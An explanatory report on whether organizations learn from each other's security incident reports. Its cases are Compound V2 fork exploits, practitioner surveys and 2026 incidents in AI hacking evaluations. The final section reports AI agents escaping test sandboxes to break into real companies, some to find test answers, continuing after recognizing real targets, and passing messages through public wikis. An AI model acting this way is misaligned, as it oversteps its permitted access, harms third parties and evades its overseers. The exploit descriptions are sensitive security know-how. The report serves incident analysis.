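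The result is different when the market is empty. Suppose an attacker deposits 2 coins, receives 2 shares and then donates 998 coins. Each share is now worth 500 coins. The attacker borrows other assets worth 300 coins and asks to withdraw 999 coins. That should require 999 ÷ 500 = 1.998 shares, but the program rounds down and takes only one. It also checks that the remaining share covers the loan, but it uses the share's value before the withdrawal, 500 coins, when only one coin will be left to back it. The attacker put in 1,000 coins and leaves with 999 plus the borrowed assets worth 300, and has no reason to repay the loan.

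On April 15, 2023, an attacker used this method on Hundred Finance, a Compound V2 fork. The attacker borrowed 500 tokenized bitcoin through a flash loan, which the borrower must repay within the same transaction. The attacker reduced the shares in an unused bitcoin market to two of the smallest possible units, donated about 500 bitcoin to the market, and borrowed 1,021 ether. The attacker then withdrew almost all the bitcoin for one unit, because the program rounded the required 1.99999992 units down to one. The attacker repeated this in other markets until the project was empty. Estimates of the loss range from $6.8 million to $7.4 million.

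According to *Hundred Finance Exploit* (0xvj, 2023), Hundred had created two markets for the same coin, and its website used only one of them. The flaw was in Compound's own code, and every new market starts out empty, whether or not it is a duplicate. But an operator who read about the exploit might have decided that the lesson was to avoid duplicate markets, much as readers of accident reports dwell on how the victim differs from them.

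BlockSec advises operators to create some shares by making a deposit when they launch a market, so that the total never returns to zero. This takes little work and no new code, but unlike a patch, it has to be repeated for every new market. The operator must make the deposit before anyone can borrow against shares in that market, and must never withdraw it.

### The forks that followed

Hundred published its postmortem on April 23, 2023, according to *Hundred Finance Hacked for $6.8 Million* (hjklvfr, 2023). Attackers then exploited at least three other Compound V2 forks in a similar way, one of them possibly twice.

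| Date of attack | Fork | Approximate loss | Time since Hundred's postmortem |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 15, 2023 | Hundred Finance | $7 million | |
| June 2023 | Midas | $0.6 million | 2 months |
| November 1, 2023 | Onyx | $2.1 million | 6 months |
| May 2024 | Sonne Finance | $20 million | 13 months |
| September 26, 2024 | Onyx (cause disputed) | $3.8 million | 17 months |

The same kind of mistake appears in programs that weren't derived from Compound. In January 2024 an attacker took about $4.5 million from Radiant, which had copied its code from another lending program, Aave. Gingu and Xie, writing for the security firm OpenZeppelin, list similar thefts at Silo, Raft, Wise and zkLend. An auditor had reported Raft's rounding error as a low-severity problem, and Raft had not fixed it.

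According to CertiK's *Post Mortem*, an audit report published on February 27, 2023, before Hundred's loss, had identified the flaw that an attacker used against Onyx that November, and Onyx had not fixed it. Hundred's loss had also given Onyx a public example, six months before the attack, of what the flaw could cost.

The second Onyx theft is harder to classify. Behnke (2024), in *Explained*, says it came soon after Onyx created a market for a coin called VUSD, and attributes it to the known Compound flaw. Onyx blamed a separate contract, used to liquidate loans backed by NFTs, and specifically denied in its postmortem that an empty market was the main problem. The security firm PeckShield, cited in ForkLog's *Hackers exploit old vulnerability to breach Onyx for $3.8 million*, found that the attacker had used both the Compound flaw and the faulty contract. If the attack needed a nearly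 empty market, an initial deposit might have prevented it, and Onyx had failed to learn from its own loss. The theft doesn't belong in the table if the faulty contract was enough by itself, because that was a new mistake.

Sonne lost the most, although its team knew about the flaw and had a procedure for avoiding it. By its own account, it had previously opened each market with borrowing disabled, made a deposit, and only then allowed people to borrow against the new coin. In May 2024 it scheduled these steps as separate transactions that anyone could trigger after a two-day delay. The attacker opened the market, enabled borrowing against the coin, and exploited the flaw before Sonne had made the deposit. An outside researcher then deposited roughly $100 worth of the coin, which protected about $6.5 million still at risk.

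Sonne therefore already knew the lesson of Hundred's postmortem, that operators should seed new markets, so repeating it would not have helped. But a write-up with instructions to open the market, seed it and enable borrowing in a single transaction might have saved $20 million.

### Venus and three related weaknesses

Venus is a lending project on the BNB Chain blockchain whose code descends from Compound's. It had a relevant audit in 2023, a loss in February 2025 and a larger one in March 2026. According to the original documents, in each case someone could change a price by sending coins to an account, but the coins went to different places and the repairs were different. Rekt's *Venus Protocol*, an anonymous commentary, simplifies this into one warning that Venus repeatedly ignored.

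In May 2023, Code4rena, a company that runs public auditing contests, examined the code for a newer set of Venus markets. In Code4rena's *VToken.mint is vulnerable to ERC4626 inflation attack* (2023), a reviewer showed that the first depositor in an empty market could use a donation to steal the second depositor's coins. A Venus developer disputed the finding, saying Venus always made an initial deposit. When the contest's judge asked where the code required one, the developer checked and found that it didn't. He promised to add the requirement and said Venus planned to put at least $10,000 into each new market. The exchange, which took about two weeks, is a rare public record of an organization changing its mind about a weakness. It took place a month after Hundred's loss, but no one involved mentioned Hundred.

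The February 2025 loss occurred on zkSync, another blockchain where Venus operates, and stemmed from wUSDM, a token issued by the company Mountain Protocol. Venus took the token's value from its own contract, and an attacker raised that value from about 1.07 to 1.76 by sending the contract about 440,000 of the coins that back the token. Venus Protocol's *Post-Mortem*, which misdates the attack to 2024, puts the net loss at $716,789. Someone had already told Mountain about the weakness, but Venus did not hear of it when deciding whether to accept the token.

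In response, Venus promised to limit how far the price of such tokens could rise, and its risk advisers looked for other assets vulnerable to the same attack. OpenZeppelin also published guidance for lending projects, *ERC-4626 Tokens in DeFi*, using wUSDM as its example. These measures all dealt with tokens that other companies had issued and left Venus's own markets unchanged.

The March 2026 attack targeted one of those markets, for a thinly traded token called THE. Venus limited the market to 14.5 million tokens but checked that limit only when someone made a deposit. Over nine months, the attacker built up a position of about 12.2 million tokens, within the limit. On March 15, wallets working with the attacker donated some 36 million more, multiplying the value of each share by 3.81. The attacker also bought enough THE to push its price from about $0.26 to $0.51. At the peak, Venus counted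 53.2 million tokens as collateral, and the attacker had borrowed about $14.9 million.

The price then collapsed, leaving Venus with about $2.15 million in debt that nobody will repay. BlockSec's *Venus Thena (THE) Incident* (2026) estimates that the attacker lost around $4.7 million on the blockchain, though they may have profited elsewhere by betting against the token.

An initial deposit would not have prevented this, because the market was far from empty, and neither would a cap on the price of interest-bearing tokens. According to Venus Protocol's *THE Market Incident Post-Mortem*, the 2023 audit had identified the way around the limit, but Venus didn't fix it because it was assessed as having "no negative side effects." This was probably a separate finding from the one about empty markets, since Venus had accepted that one and promised to fix it.

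The reviewer who reported the empty-market flaw had suggested two remedies. The simpler one, which is close to what Venus promised, was to create shares that nobody could ever withdraw. This solved the reported problem but not the pattern behind it. The other remedy would have removed that pattern by having the program keep its own record of deposits instead of relying on the account balance, so that donations had no effect. If Venus had made this change throughout its older code as well, the March 2026 attacker could not have exceeded the limit by this route.

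Venus has since promised to apply the limit to every increase in a market's balance and to have its whole core system audited again. After the attack, the security firm Hacken urged other Compound V2 forks to check whether direct transfers bypass their own limits, according to Rekt. This advice is unusually easy to act on because it identifies the projects likely to share the flaw and gives them a specific test.

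### Prices read at the wrong moment

Hundred Finance had already lost money to another known attack in March 2022, a year before the empty-market theft. Rekt's *Hundred Finance* recounts that the attack used reentrancy, the same mechanism that had hit a project called CREAM in August 2021. In a reentrancy attack, a program sends coins to an outside program before it has finished updating its own records, and the outside program calls it again before the update is complete. In the simplest case, the attacker withdraws the same money twice. Developers usually prevent this with a lock that refuses a second call until the first has finished.

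Read-only reentrancy gets around the lock because the second call only reads a price and doesn't change anything. Suppose a trading pool holds 100 coins of type A and 100 of type B, each worth $1, and has issued 200 shares, so each share is worth $1. An attacker who owns 100 shares withdraws them. The pool cancels the shares and pays out 50 A coins, but the attacker's program takes control before the pool sends the 50 B coins. Until it sends them, the pool holds $150 in coins and has 100 shares, so each share appears to be worth $1.50. A lending project that reads the price during that time will lend too much against the pool's shares.

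In April 2022 the auditing firm ChainSecurity found that lending projects were exposed to this through Curve, a large trading program. It privately warned those it could identify, including MakerDAO, and they protected themselves before it published the details that October. Attackers afterward took money from other projects: about $220,000 from Market.xyz that month, $3.6 million from dForce in February 2023, and $800,000 from Sturdy in June 2023 by a similar route through another trading program, Balancer.

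Conic Finance lost more than $3 million in July 2023 even though it had a defense against this attack. Its code ran the check only for pools containing ether, and it identified ether by an address that some of Curve's newer pools did not use. Like Sonne, Conic had understood the published lesson but made a mistake in applying it. Projects in this position would benefit more from a test they could run against their own code than from a longer explanation of the flaw.

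The private warnings appear to have worked better than the publication, but the two groups differed. ChainSecurity looked for projects with a lot of money at risk, which probably had the best security teams. ChainSecurity also told them they were affected, as in the notification trials.

### Copycats after publication

A write-up that helps other forks can also help thieves, as vulnerability notices do. In *BlockScope*, Yi, Fang and colleagues (2022) tested how easily public reports of flaws could be used to attack forks of Bitcoin. One flaw allowed an attacker to run malicious code through a wallet program. They followed a published write-up of the attack on Bitcoin's own software and made it work on all five forks that had the flaw. Another flaw could expose a user's private keys. With minor changes, a script from the original public report worked on six forks.

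Yet DeFi attackers often don't need a write-up. In August 2022, a faulty update to Nomad, a service for moving coins between blockchains, let anyone withdraw other people's money. Within hours, people using hundreds of addresses took about $190 million. Many of them copied an earlier thief's transaction, which was public, and only had to replace the receiving address with their own.

The same was true of the attack on Hundred. Anyone with the skill to repeat it could study it on the blockchain, so withholding the postmortem would have hidden the method from few serious attackers, but it would have denied an explanation to fork operators who could not reconstruct the attack themselves. The other Compound forks in the table also had at least two months to respond, and most had over six. In DeFi, publishing an explanation soon after a theft probably helps defenders more than attackers. This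 argument is much weaker for a breach inside a company, where the attacker's steps are not public, and for a flaw that nobody has exploited yet, such as the one whose details ChainSecurity held back for six months.

### TrueUSD's repair at the source

Sometimes one organization can remove a weakness for everyone. Compound's markets include a function that lets anyone transfer coins sent to a market by mistake to the project's administrators. The function blocks transfers of the market's own coin, which it identifies by its blockchain address. But TrueUSD, a coin meant to be worth one dollar, had two working addresses because its issuer kept the old one active after moving to a new contract. By giving the old address, anyone could make the function transfer all the TrueUSD out of the market.

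Under the exchange-rate formula, this would have made that market's shares suddenly look much less valuable, which an attacker could exploit. ChainSecurity reported the problem, and TrueUSD's issuer stopped the old address from working in February 2022, before anyone had used the flaw to steal anything. The issuer's change protected all the affected protocols, of which there may have been as many as 30.

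This was a better result than any in the Compound series, even though the other protocols changed nothing and some may never have known they were at risk. TrueUSD's issuer could act for everyone, as Amazon did with its default settings. Nobody can do that for the forks of Compound V2, because each runs its own copy of the code.

### Counting the forks that did act

The table of victims leaves out every fork whose developers read about the Hundred exploit, seeded their markets and had no further trouble. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Onyx hacked for $3.8 million via the same exploit used against them* says that projects "regularly fail to patch" the known bugs in Compound's code. The site collects cryptocurrency disasters, so a project that patched would fall outside its scope.

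The table includes four of the more than 100 forks, but this doesn't show that the other 96% learned from Hundred. A fork that opened no new markets after April 2023 and had no empty ones was not exposed. Others held too little money to be worth attacking, or had already shut down. Four victims would be a terrible record if only ten forks were ever worth attacking in this way, but quite a good one if 80 were. Nobody seems to have published how many forks were exposed or how many seeded their markets, although both should be possible to estimate from blockchain records.

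Audits create the same problem. We know that Onyx and Venus left audit findings unrepaired because attackers later exploited the flaws and drew attention to the findings. Zellic's *Rounding issue in Aave pool* warned a project called Molend about a flaw in new markets that Aave had already fixed in its original code. If a project repairs its copy after a warning like that, the only record of the repair may be a line in an audit report.

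BlockScope counts copied vulnerabilities in a different kind of software, the underlying blockchain software of 16 popular cryptocurrencies, all of it wholly or partly copied from Bitcoin or Ethereum. Yi and colleagues took 38 security fixes from the two originals, used a tool to search the copies for code resembling the unfixed version, and checked the results by hand.

| Copied from | Flaws already fixed | Flaws still present | Share fixed |
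|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin (11 projects) | 119 | 104 | 53% |
| Ethereum (5 projects) | 19 | 6 | 76% |
| Both | 138 | 110 | 56% |

A list of victims would not have shown those 138 repairs. However, the repairs were spread very unevenly. Three of the Bitcoin forks (Qtum, Bitcoin Cash and Litecoin) made 63% of the Bitcoin group's repairs, while another five, including Dogecoin and Zcash, made only six in total.

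The repairs were also slow. Among the six Bitcoin forks with enough data, only DigiByte kept pace with Bitcoin's own releases. Four of the others released fewer than 20% of their fixes within 200 days, and most of Dash's fixes took more than 800 days. The Ethereum forks released about half of their fixes within roughly 100 days.

Even the 56% overstates how much these projects learned from public reports. A fork that regularly copies the original's latest code gets the security fixes even if nobody working on it has read about them. Three of the fixes credited to Avalanche were already in the code when the project began. But these projects were among the largest cryptocurrencies at the time, and obscure forks may well have done worse.

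Yi and colleagues then reported all 110 remaining flaws to the projects. By July 2022, developers had fixed 30, accepted another 10, acknowledged 34 without promising a repair, and rejected four. They had not yet responded to the other 32. The study had no comparison group, but most of these flaws had been public for years, so the reports probably caused many of the 30 repairs. DigiByte had the best record of keeping up with Bitcoin's updates but answered none of the 11 reports it received.

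The researchers also noticed that developers were more willing to fix flaws that had a CVE number. Dogecoin, for example, quickly released a new version after fixing two numbered flaws, but put others without numbers on a to-do list. The developers may have taken the number as evidence that the problem was real. Or they may have been fixing the most serious flaws first, and those are more likely to have a number.

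Auditors can pass on a lesson to projects that never read the original report. After a large theft from Balancer in November 2025, Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) explained how the firm had changed its standards as rounding attacks became more common. In 2021 it had rated the arithmetic in some of Balancer's code "Moderate." It now rates any project without a comprehensive approach to rounding "Weak." Such a project will get the lower rating even if its developers have never heard of Hundred Finance, although they may choose not to act on it, as Onyx and Venus showed.

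## What practitioners say they take from incident reports

Blockchain records can show that a project changed its code, but not whether anyone there had read about Hundred Finance. Researchers have to ask an organization's staff why it changed, and they have seldom asked about other organizations' incidents. Patterson, Nurse and Franqueira (2023), in *Learning from cyber security incidents*, screened 3,986 articles and found 30 relevant papers. None examined what happens when an organization shares its lessons with peers. The review looked mainly for studies of organizations that had suffered the incident themselves, so it may have missed some work on peers.

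The 30 papers suggest that many organizations learn little even from their own incidents. Investigations were often superficial, and a public report cannot include an underlying cause that nobody looked for. Few organizations made sure they acted on the lessons, and none of the papers described an organization that measured whether its changes worked.

### What organizations say prompted them to improve

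In mid-2025, researchers for the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) asked 521 medium and large businesses and 273 charities with incomes above £1 million which factors had helped improve their security over the previous year. The table gives five of the survey's eleven factors.

| Factor | Businesses | Charities |
|---|---|---|
| Advice from outside security experts | 64% | 60% |
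| Reports of incidents in general | 61% | 56% |
| Reports of incidents at others in the same sector | 51% | 41% |
| Findings from a security review or test | 49% | 43% |
| The organization's own incidents | 41% | 29% |

About half of these businesses chose incidents at their peers as a reason they improved their security, but respondents could choose several factors. The businesses' percentages for all eleven factors add up to 491, so the average business chose almost five. A firm that had also received a consultant's advice and new demands from its insurer might have made the same changes without any incident report.

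The question covered news stories as well as detailed postmortems. The share of businesses that chose incidents in their sector rose from 41% to 51% in a year when attacks on major retailers were in the news. People often mentioned such attacks unprompted in the 24 follow-up interviews.

The figures were lower for more demanding questions. 52% of large businesses and 31% of medium-sized ones said that an incident at another organization in their sector had influenced their actions at least a fair amount. A UK government summary of the survey's first round, in 2021, reports that 20% of charities had changed a security policy or process in the previous year because of an incident elsewhere in their sector.

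Even 20% is far more than the 3% or less of peer sites that added a second provider after the attack on Dyn. Both figures can be right, because the survey counts any change after any incident, while the Dyn study counts one type of change after one attack. A charity that rewrote its password policy after reading about a breach would count in the survey even if it had not fixed the weakness behind that breach.

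The UK government survey also tracks the same organizations over time, so it can show whether they improved without relying on how people explain their own motives. If reports of other organizations' incidents led to widespread improvement, organizations with no incident of their own should have improved too. They showed no statistically significant tendency to improve, whereas those that had suffered an incident improved significantly on eight of the measures tracked. For example, organizations that had suffered a harmful incident adopted incident response plans at 2.8 times the rate at which they dropped them, compared with 1.1 times for organizations with no incident.

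This check could miss some learning. A firm might inspect its servers after a news story without adopting any policy the survey tracks, and some groups may have been too small to show a modest improvement. Still, the result is consistent with the Dyn study.

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's larger *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which covered 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities of all sizes, also found more awareness than action. In follow-up interviews, people said publicized attacks had made cyber risk a higher priority in their organizations. Yet the share of businesses that ran staff training or awareness sessions stayed at 19%, and the share of small businesses that had assessed their cyber risks fell from 48% to 41%. Among businesses with fewer than ten employees, the share requiring two-factor authentication did rise, from 35% to 43%, but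 the survey cannot show whether news of attacks was the reason.

### Using other organizations' incidents to win funding

In the UK government interviews, some people said a big news story had made them recheck their own systems, and some then decided those systems were secure enough. Others used such stories to persuade their managers. One charity interviewee said a publicized attack "gives me ammunition internally" for funding requests. Interviews from the 2021 round similarly suggest that high-profile cases sometimes made boards more interested in security and more willing to pay for certification.

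Patterson, Nurse and Franqueira (2024) heard much the same in the interviews for *I don't think we're there yet*. Between October 2022 and April 2023, they spoke to 34 senior security practitioners, each at a different large organization operating in the UK. The practitioners wanted to hear more about incidents elsewhere, but said these received less priority and funding than their own. One said that people in Germany do not experience an incident in Spain in the same way. Still, some described security investments their organizations had made after an incident at another firm.

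These accounts suggest that practitioners often use a report as a warning that a risk is real, and less often to learn which weakness to look for. That would fit both Ashraf's finding that internal controls improved after breaches at peers and the lack of a clear effect on web servers in the Apache study.

Money that a report helps to win may go to something unrelated to the incident. Some practitioners told Patterson and colleagues that their organizations had used incidents to justify spending they already wanted. One observed that people from patch management tended to see patching as the most important thing. A security chief with that background might cite a breach caused by missing multi-factor authentication to get a patching tool approved. The chief could then truthfully say in a survey that the report had helped to improve security, even if the firm still lacked multi-factor authentication.

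Patterson and colleagues interviewed one volunteer per organization, found many of them through professional networks, and could not independently check their accounts. These volunteers probably overstate how well their organizations learn, so their admission that other firms' incidents get less attention is more credible than any claim of success.

None of the 34 organizations had deliberately assessed whether its way of learning from incidents worked, though many practitioners pointed out that the same incident had not happened again. Patterson (2025), in *Organisational Learning From Cyber Security Incidents*, later presented recommendations for better learning to more than 20 practitioners, who endorsed six of them. The advice therefore seems sensible to experts, but nobody has yet shown that following it prevents incidents.

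### Lessons that are too specific or too vague

Engineers who want to learn from a report may find that its lessons don't fit their own systems. In *Learning From Lessons Learned*, Sillito and Pope (2024) analyzed 13 public incident reports from companies including GitHub, Cloudflare, Slack and Epic Games, and interviewed seven people with experience of learning from failures. Of the 50 lessons that the companies said they had learned, 14 were about how their own core systems behaved and 12 were about how they responded to incidents.

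Only 29 of the 50 lessons came with an action that the company planned to take. The companies may have recorded other actions elsewhere, or intended some lessons only as general guidance. But an outside reader can often do more with a planned action than with a lesson alone. One company, for instance, planned to look for problems like the one behind its outage by testing its older software with large amounts of unexpected input, which any firm with old software could also do.

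One interviewee said his team's lessons were often "extremely specific", such as having missed some tests, and that the team struggled to find anything worth sharing. Another could not easily tell which of his own organization's incident reports applied to the systems he ran. He did not have time to read them all, and guessed that one every two or three weeks was worth reading. An outsider choosing among reports from hundreds of companies would find this even harder.

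A lesson can also be too general to act on. Sillito and Pope recount how a configuration change at a large technology company caused a failure that affected millions of users. The engineers summed up a key lesson as "configuration is code", but when they discussed it over lunch in 2018, they disagreed about what it meant for the company. They eventually designed a tool to manage configuration changes across the company, but five years later nobody had started building it.

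The same slogan would have fit the CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare outages, but engineers at other companies would not have learned from it what to check. An instruction to look for automatic processes that skip health checks would apply to other firms too, and an engineer could carry it out.

Incident reports sometimes record lessons their writers already knew. During one outage, engineers noticed a recent change to the system, decided it was irrelevant and did not reverse it. In their report, they called this "less a lesson learned than a maxim ignored". Readers of such a report may also already know the rule, as Sonne Finance did, and need a procedure that makes it hard to forget.

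Sillito and Pope describe their findings as preliminary, and 13 reports cannot represent the whole industry. Companies that publish a list of lessons are also probably more thorough than most.

### What public accounts leave out

Public reports also omit much of what engineers find useful in internal ones. Adaptive Capacity Labs' *What makes public posts about incidents different from analysis write-ups* describes the differences. In a good internal analysis, engineers tell their colleagues what they saw during the incident, which explanations they considered, what options they had and what made the decisions difficult. Staff in public relations, legal, marketing or finance often write, edit or approve the public version. It usually contains an apology and a broad description of planned improvements, and companies tend to publish one only for severe or high-profile incidents.

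This is a consultancy's observation, and it includes no counts. Some public reports contain far more detail, including a 2019 Cloudflare report that Adaptive Capacity Labs cites as compelling.

The study of twelve engineers described earlier shows why the missing material matters. At their company, lists of fixes were less important than understanding how the systems worked and what pressures each team faced. Yet according to *Beyond the 'Fix-It' Treadmill* in Communications of the ACM, 91% of the practitioners surveyed saw recording such a list as the core purpose of reviewing an incident.

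In one case there, a security engineer disabled some options in networking code shared by teams across the company. Days later, another team released a new version of its service and caused an outage. The review found that the security team had no record of which teams used which version of the shared code. The repair itself would be of little use to another company, but any company with shared code could check whether it keeps such a record. A public summary that mentioned only the repair would omit the missing record.

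Public accounts also very rarely link to earlier ones, according to Adaptive Capacity Labs. A company wants to assure customers that it understands the problem and will prevent a repeat, and linking to a similar incident in its past would undermine that assurance. Cloudflare's account of its December 2025 outage was an exception, as it acknowledged the one in November. A company could find it just as awkward to cite another company's incident, since customers might ask why it had not acted on the warning.

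Without links between incident reports, readers have trouble finding related incidents, and researchers cannot use citations to trace who learned from whom. A lack of citations is only weak evidence that organizations are not learning from each other, because a company could have changed its systems after reading a competitor's postmortem and never mentioned it in public.

### Fear of putting the cause in writing

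Some findings never reach even the internal report. A frank postmortem may become evidence against the company that wrote it, because the other side in a lawsuit can often demand relevant documents (a process called discovery in US courts). Legal privilege protects confidential communication between a client and its lawyers, but it may not cover an engineer's account of what went wrong.

More than half of the practitioners Patterson and colleagues interviewed said fear of legal or regulatory consequences significantly affected how deeply their organizations investigated incidents and what they did afterwards. One said their organization thought carefully about what to document because of legal discovery, and that litigation had had "the most chilling effect" on learning. Another described "nervousness about writing down root causes and learnings". If the internal document omits the cause,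 publishing it in full will not reveal that cause.

The interviews do not show how many findings went unrecorded, or how often a written finding has harmed a company in court. Companies may fear legal harm more than the risk warrants. Patterson and colleagues cite research finding that EU data protection rules made organizations less willing to share security data, although the rules allow it. Even exaggerated fear can keep a cause out of a report. Some interviewees shared lessons with regulators after removing identifying details, and they wanted a way to share more widely without legal repercussions.

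Suppliers also withhold information from their own customers. All 34 organizations had contracts that required suppliers to report security incidents, but practitioners complained that suppliers were not open about incidents, and one said their organization sometimes learned of them from the press.

Olsson, Hell and colleagues surveyed 16 companies in Sweden for *Sharing of vulnerability information among companies* (2019) and found that they were open to sharing such information but less inclined to offer it without being asked. Most considered the information sensitive, yet they generally did not think that sharing it would harm their security or their business.

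Software suppliers tended to say they shared this information with customers, while companies that acquired software tended to say they did not receive it. Both could be telling the truth, because the companies surveyed did not necessarily trade with each other, but the mismatch is a reason to be careful with any company's description of its own openness. The sample is also weak, because the researchers approached 84 large listed companies, got three replies, and recruited most of the other participants through a cybersecurity project and their own professional contacts. Companies that ignored the survey may well be less willing to share than those that replied.

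## How AI developers responded to each other's agent incidents

Security practitioners complained that suppliers were not open with them about incidents. In the summer of 2026, a fault at one supplier affected four of the largest AI developers, and the public accounts contain enough dates to trace who told whom.

The sequence began with a different incident, an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents were responsible. During an internal test of hacking ability, they had escaped an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers.

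OpenAI's first account was short and preliminary. Within three days, executives at other AI companies were asking for more details, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). OpenAI promised a technical report and published it on August 26. For the first week, other developers had a warning that the risk was real and an outline of events, but no postmortem.

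### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic began looking for similar incidents on July 23, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It searched the records of its own hacking tests for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. It found suspicious records that day and stopped all such tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organizations. It published the report on July 30.

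The incidents were easy to miss. They occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic examined, so a random check of 500 runs would have had a 2% chance of including one. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

The cause also differed. OpenAI's agents had used an unknown software flaw to get past a barrier, while Claude met no barrier. An outside company called Irregular had built the tests, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic left the test machines with a live internet connection. Anthropic had searched for incidents with a similar outcome, whatever their cause. A developer that checked only for OpenAI's software flaw would have found nothing and might have decided that the incident held no lesson for it, as readers of accident reports often do.

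Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search. This is strong evidence of uptake for a case report, because Anthropic made the statement only nine days after the disclosure and its staff had looked for the same thing OpenAI had described. US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic in September that nothing in its answers to him suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. "Ever" may be too strong, because one of the victims could have noticed and complained. But the April incident had already gone undetected for about three months, and the disclosure only needs to have made the search happen sooner to count as uptake.

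### The contractor's role

Another possible explanation is that Irregular, which tests unreleased models for several developers, discovered the fault first and privately told its customers. Their disclosures would then have come close together even if OpenAI had published nothing.

The dates make this less likely in Anthropic's case. Anthropic reports that it told Irregular about the incidents on July 27, four days after it started searching, and that neither company had known about the open connection before then. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* is consistent with this account, as it says the firm disabled the faulty test after working on the problem with one of its customers. But both companies have an interest in how these events are described. Casar had asked whether anyone at either firm noticed unusual traffic before July 23, and he complained that Anthropic had not answered.

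The other developers reported their incidents because Irregular had notified them. On August 4, OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular had told it on July 29 about a similar incident involving OpenAI's models. Meta also learned of its case from Irregular, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. Irregular described that case as the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed, as reported in Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

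The table also includes the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before and after release, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Neither had any part in Irregular's fault.

| Organization | How it found out | When it found out | When it went public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure | July 23–24 | July 30 |
| AISI | Its own security monitoring | July 28 | August 4 |
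| OpenAI (tests at Irregular) | Irregular told it | July 29 | August 4 |
| Meta | Irregular told it | Late July | August 5 |
| Google | Irregular told it | End of July | September 18 |
| Wikimedia Foundation | Searched its own sites for activity seen elsewhere | Not stated | Early October |

Only one of the four developers responded directly to a public report. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search, Anthropic told its contractor, Irregular, and Irregular told three other customers. The public report may still have been essential, because Irregular might not have discovered the fault for months without Anthropic's call. But Irregular warned the other customers privately, and that took only a few days. Like the researchers in the notification trials, Irregular knew exactly who was affected.

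Anthropic encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews. Some may have done so, found nothing and seen no reason to announce it, so the public record cannot show how many conducted reviews.

### A risky test four days after the disclosure

AISI started a series of hacking tests on July 25 and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. AISI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 28, and staff stopped the tests within an hour. They found no resulting harm.

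AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that the institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." It does not mention whether anyone reconsidered the test after OpenAI's disclosure.

Four days is a short time to change an established practice. AISI's staff could also have thought the disclosure did not apply to them, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a sealed environment and AISI's environment was open by design. But the disclosure showed that agents might attack real companies to complete a test if they could reach them. By that reading, AISI's test was more dangerous than OpenAI's, because its agents could reach companies without escaping first.

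A private warning might have been more effective. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. By July 24, the day before AISI's tests began, Anthropic knew that the same model had attacked real systems during one of its own tests. Neither organization's public account mentions Anthropic warning AISI at the time.

### Google's seven-week silence

Google's three incidents took place in May. Google learned of them at the end of July and decided that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them on September 18, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Google said it had stayed silent because its Gemini model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it determined that the company was real, as quoted in software developer Simon Willison's log of these incidents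 (2026).

Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's security team contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to the tests. Google's silence probably deprived other Irregular customers of little practical advice, because three developers had already described the same fault, which Irregular said it had fixed.

Outsiders lost evidence about how models behave. Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and continued. A developer deciding how far to trust a model to stop itself would want to know about both. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* pointed out in August that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer, so an outsider could have suspected a Google case earlier, but only Google or Irregular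 could confirm it.

### Wikimedia's search

In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had used little-visited public wikis to exchange messages and had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May. According to Willison's log, the Wikimedia Foundation then investigated whether agents had "similarly affected" its sites. It found edits to its wikis, unsuccessful attempts to misuse a note-taking tool, and heavy traffic, including hundreds of thousands of queries to one of its databases. The edits seem to have started on May 12, almost five months before Wikimedia reported them.

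Wikimedia's investigation is a second case in which one organization's incident led another to search its own records, though Wikimedia was a potential victim, not an AI developer. Wikimedia did not share a contractor with the owners of the other wikis. OpenAI had promised to notify the owners of affected services, so Wikimedia could have received a private tip, but it describes the investigation as its own.

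Public detail is especially useful for such a search because a website's staff cannot inspect OpenAI's records. If someone publishes the dates and the traces the agents left, the staff can look for them in their own traffic. OpenAI's first disclosure contained little of this detail.

### A second look at Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's first search missed an incident. To publish quickly, the company had relied on AI agents to go through the records, and they overlooked a group of test runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting records for a review by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. The runs included a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September.

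Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. The test instructions had told Claude that it had no internet access, so it seemed to have mistaken real companies for part of the exercise. Its researchers later reran parts of the tests with altered evidence. They concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that their targets were real, and had been too willing to risk harm to finish the task. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims in July based only on the models' stated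 reasoning.

The two explanations call for different fixes. A developer that had read only the July account would check its network connections. The September account also gives developers reason to doubt that a model will stop when a connection has been left open by mistake. Publishing within a week let other developers act sooner, but those who relied on the first version had to go back and read the correction.

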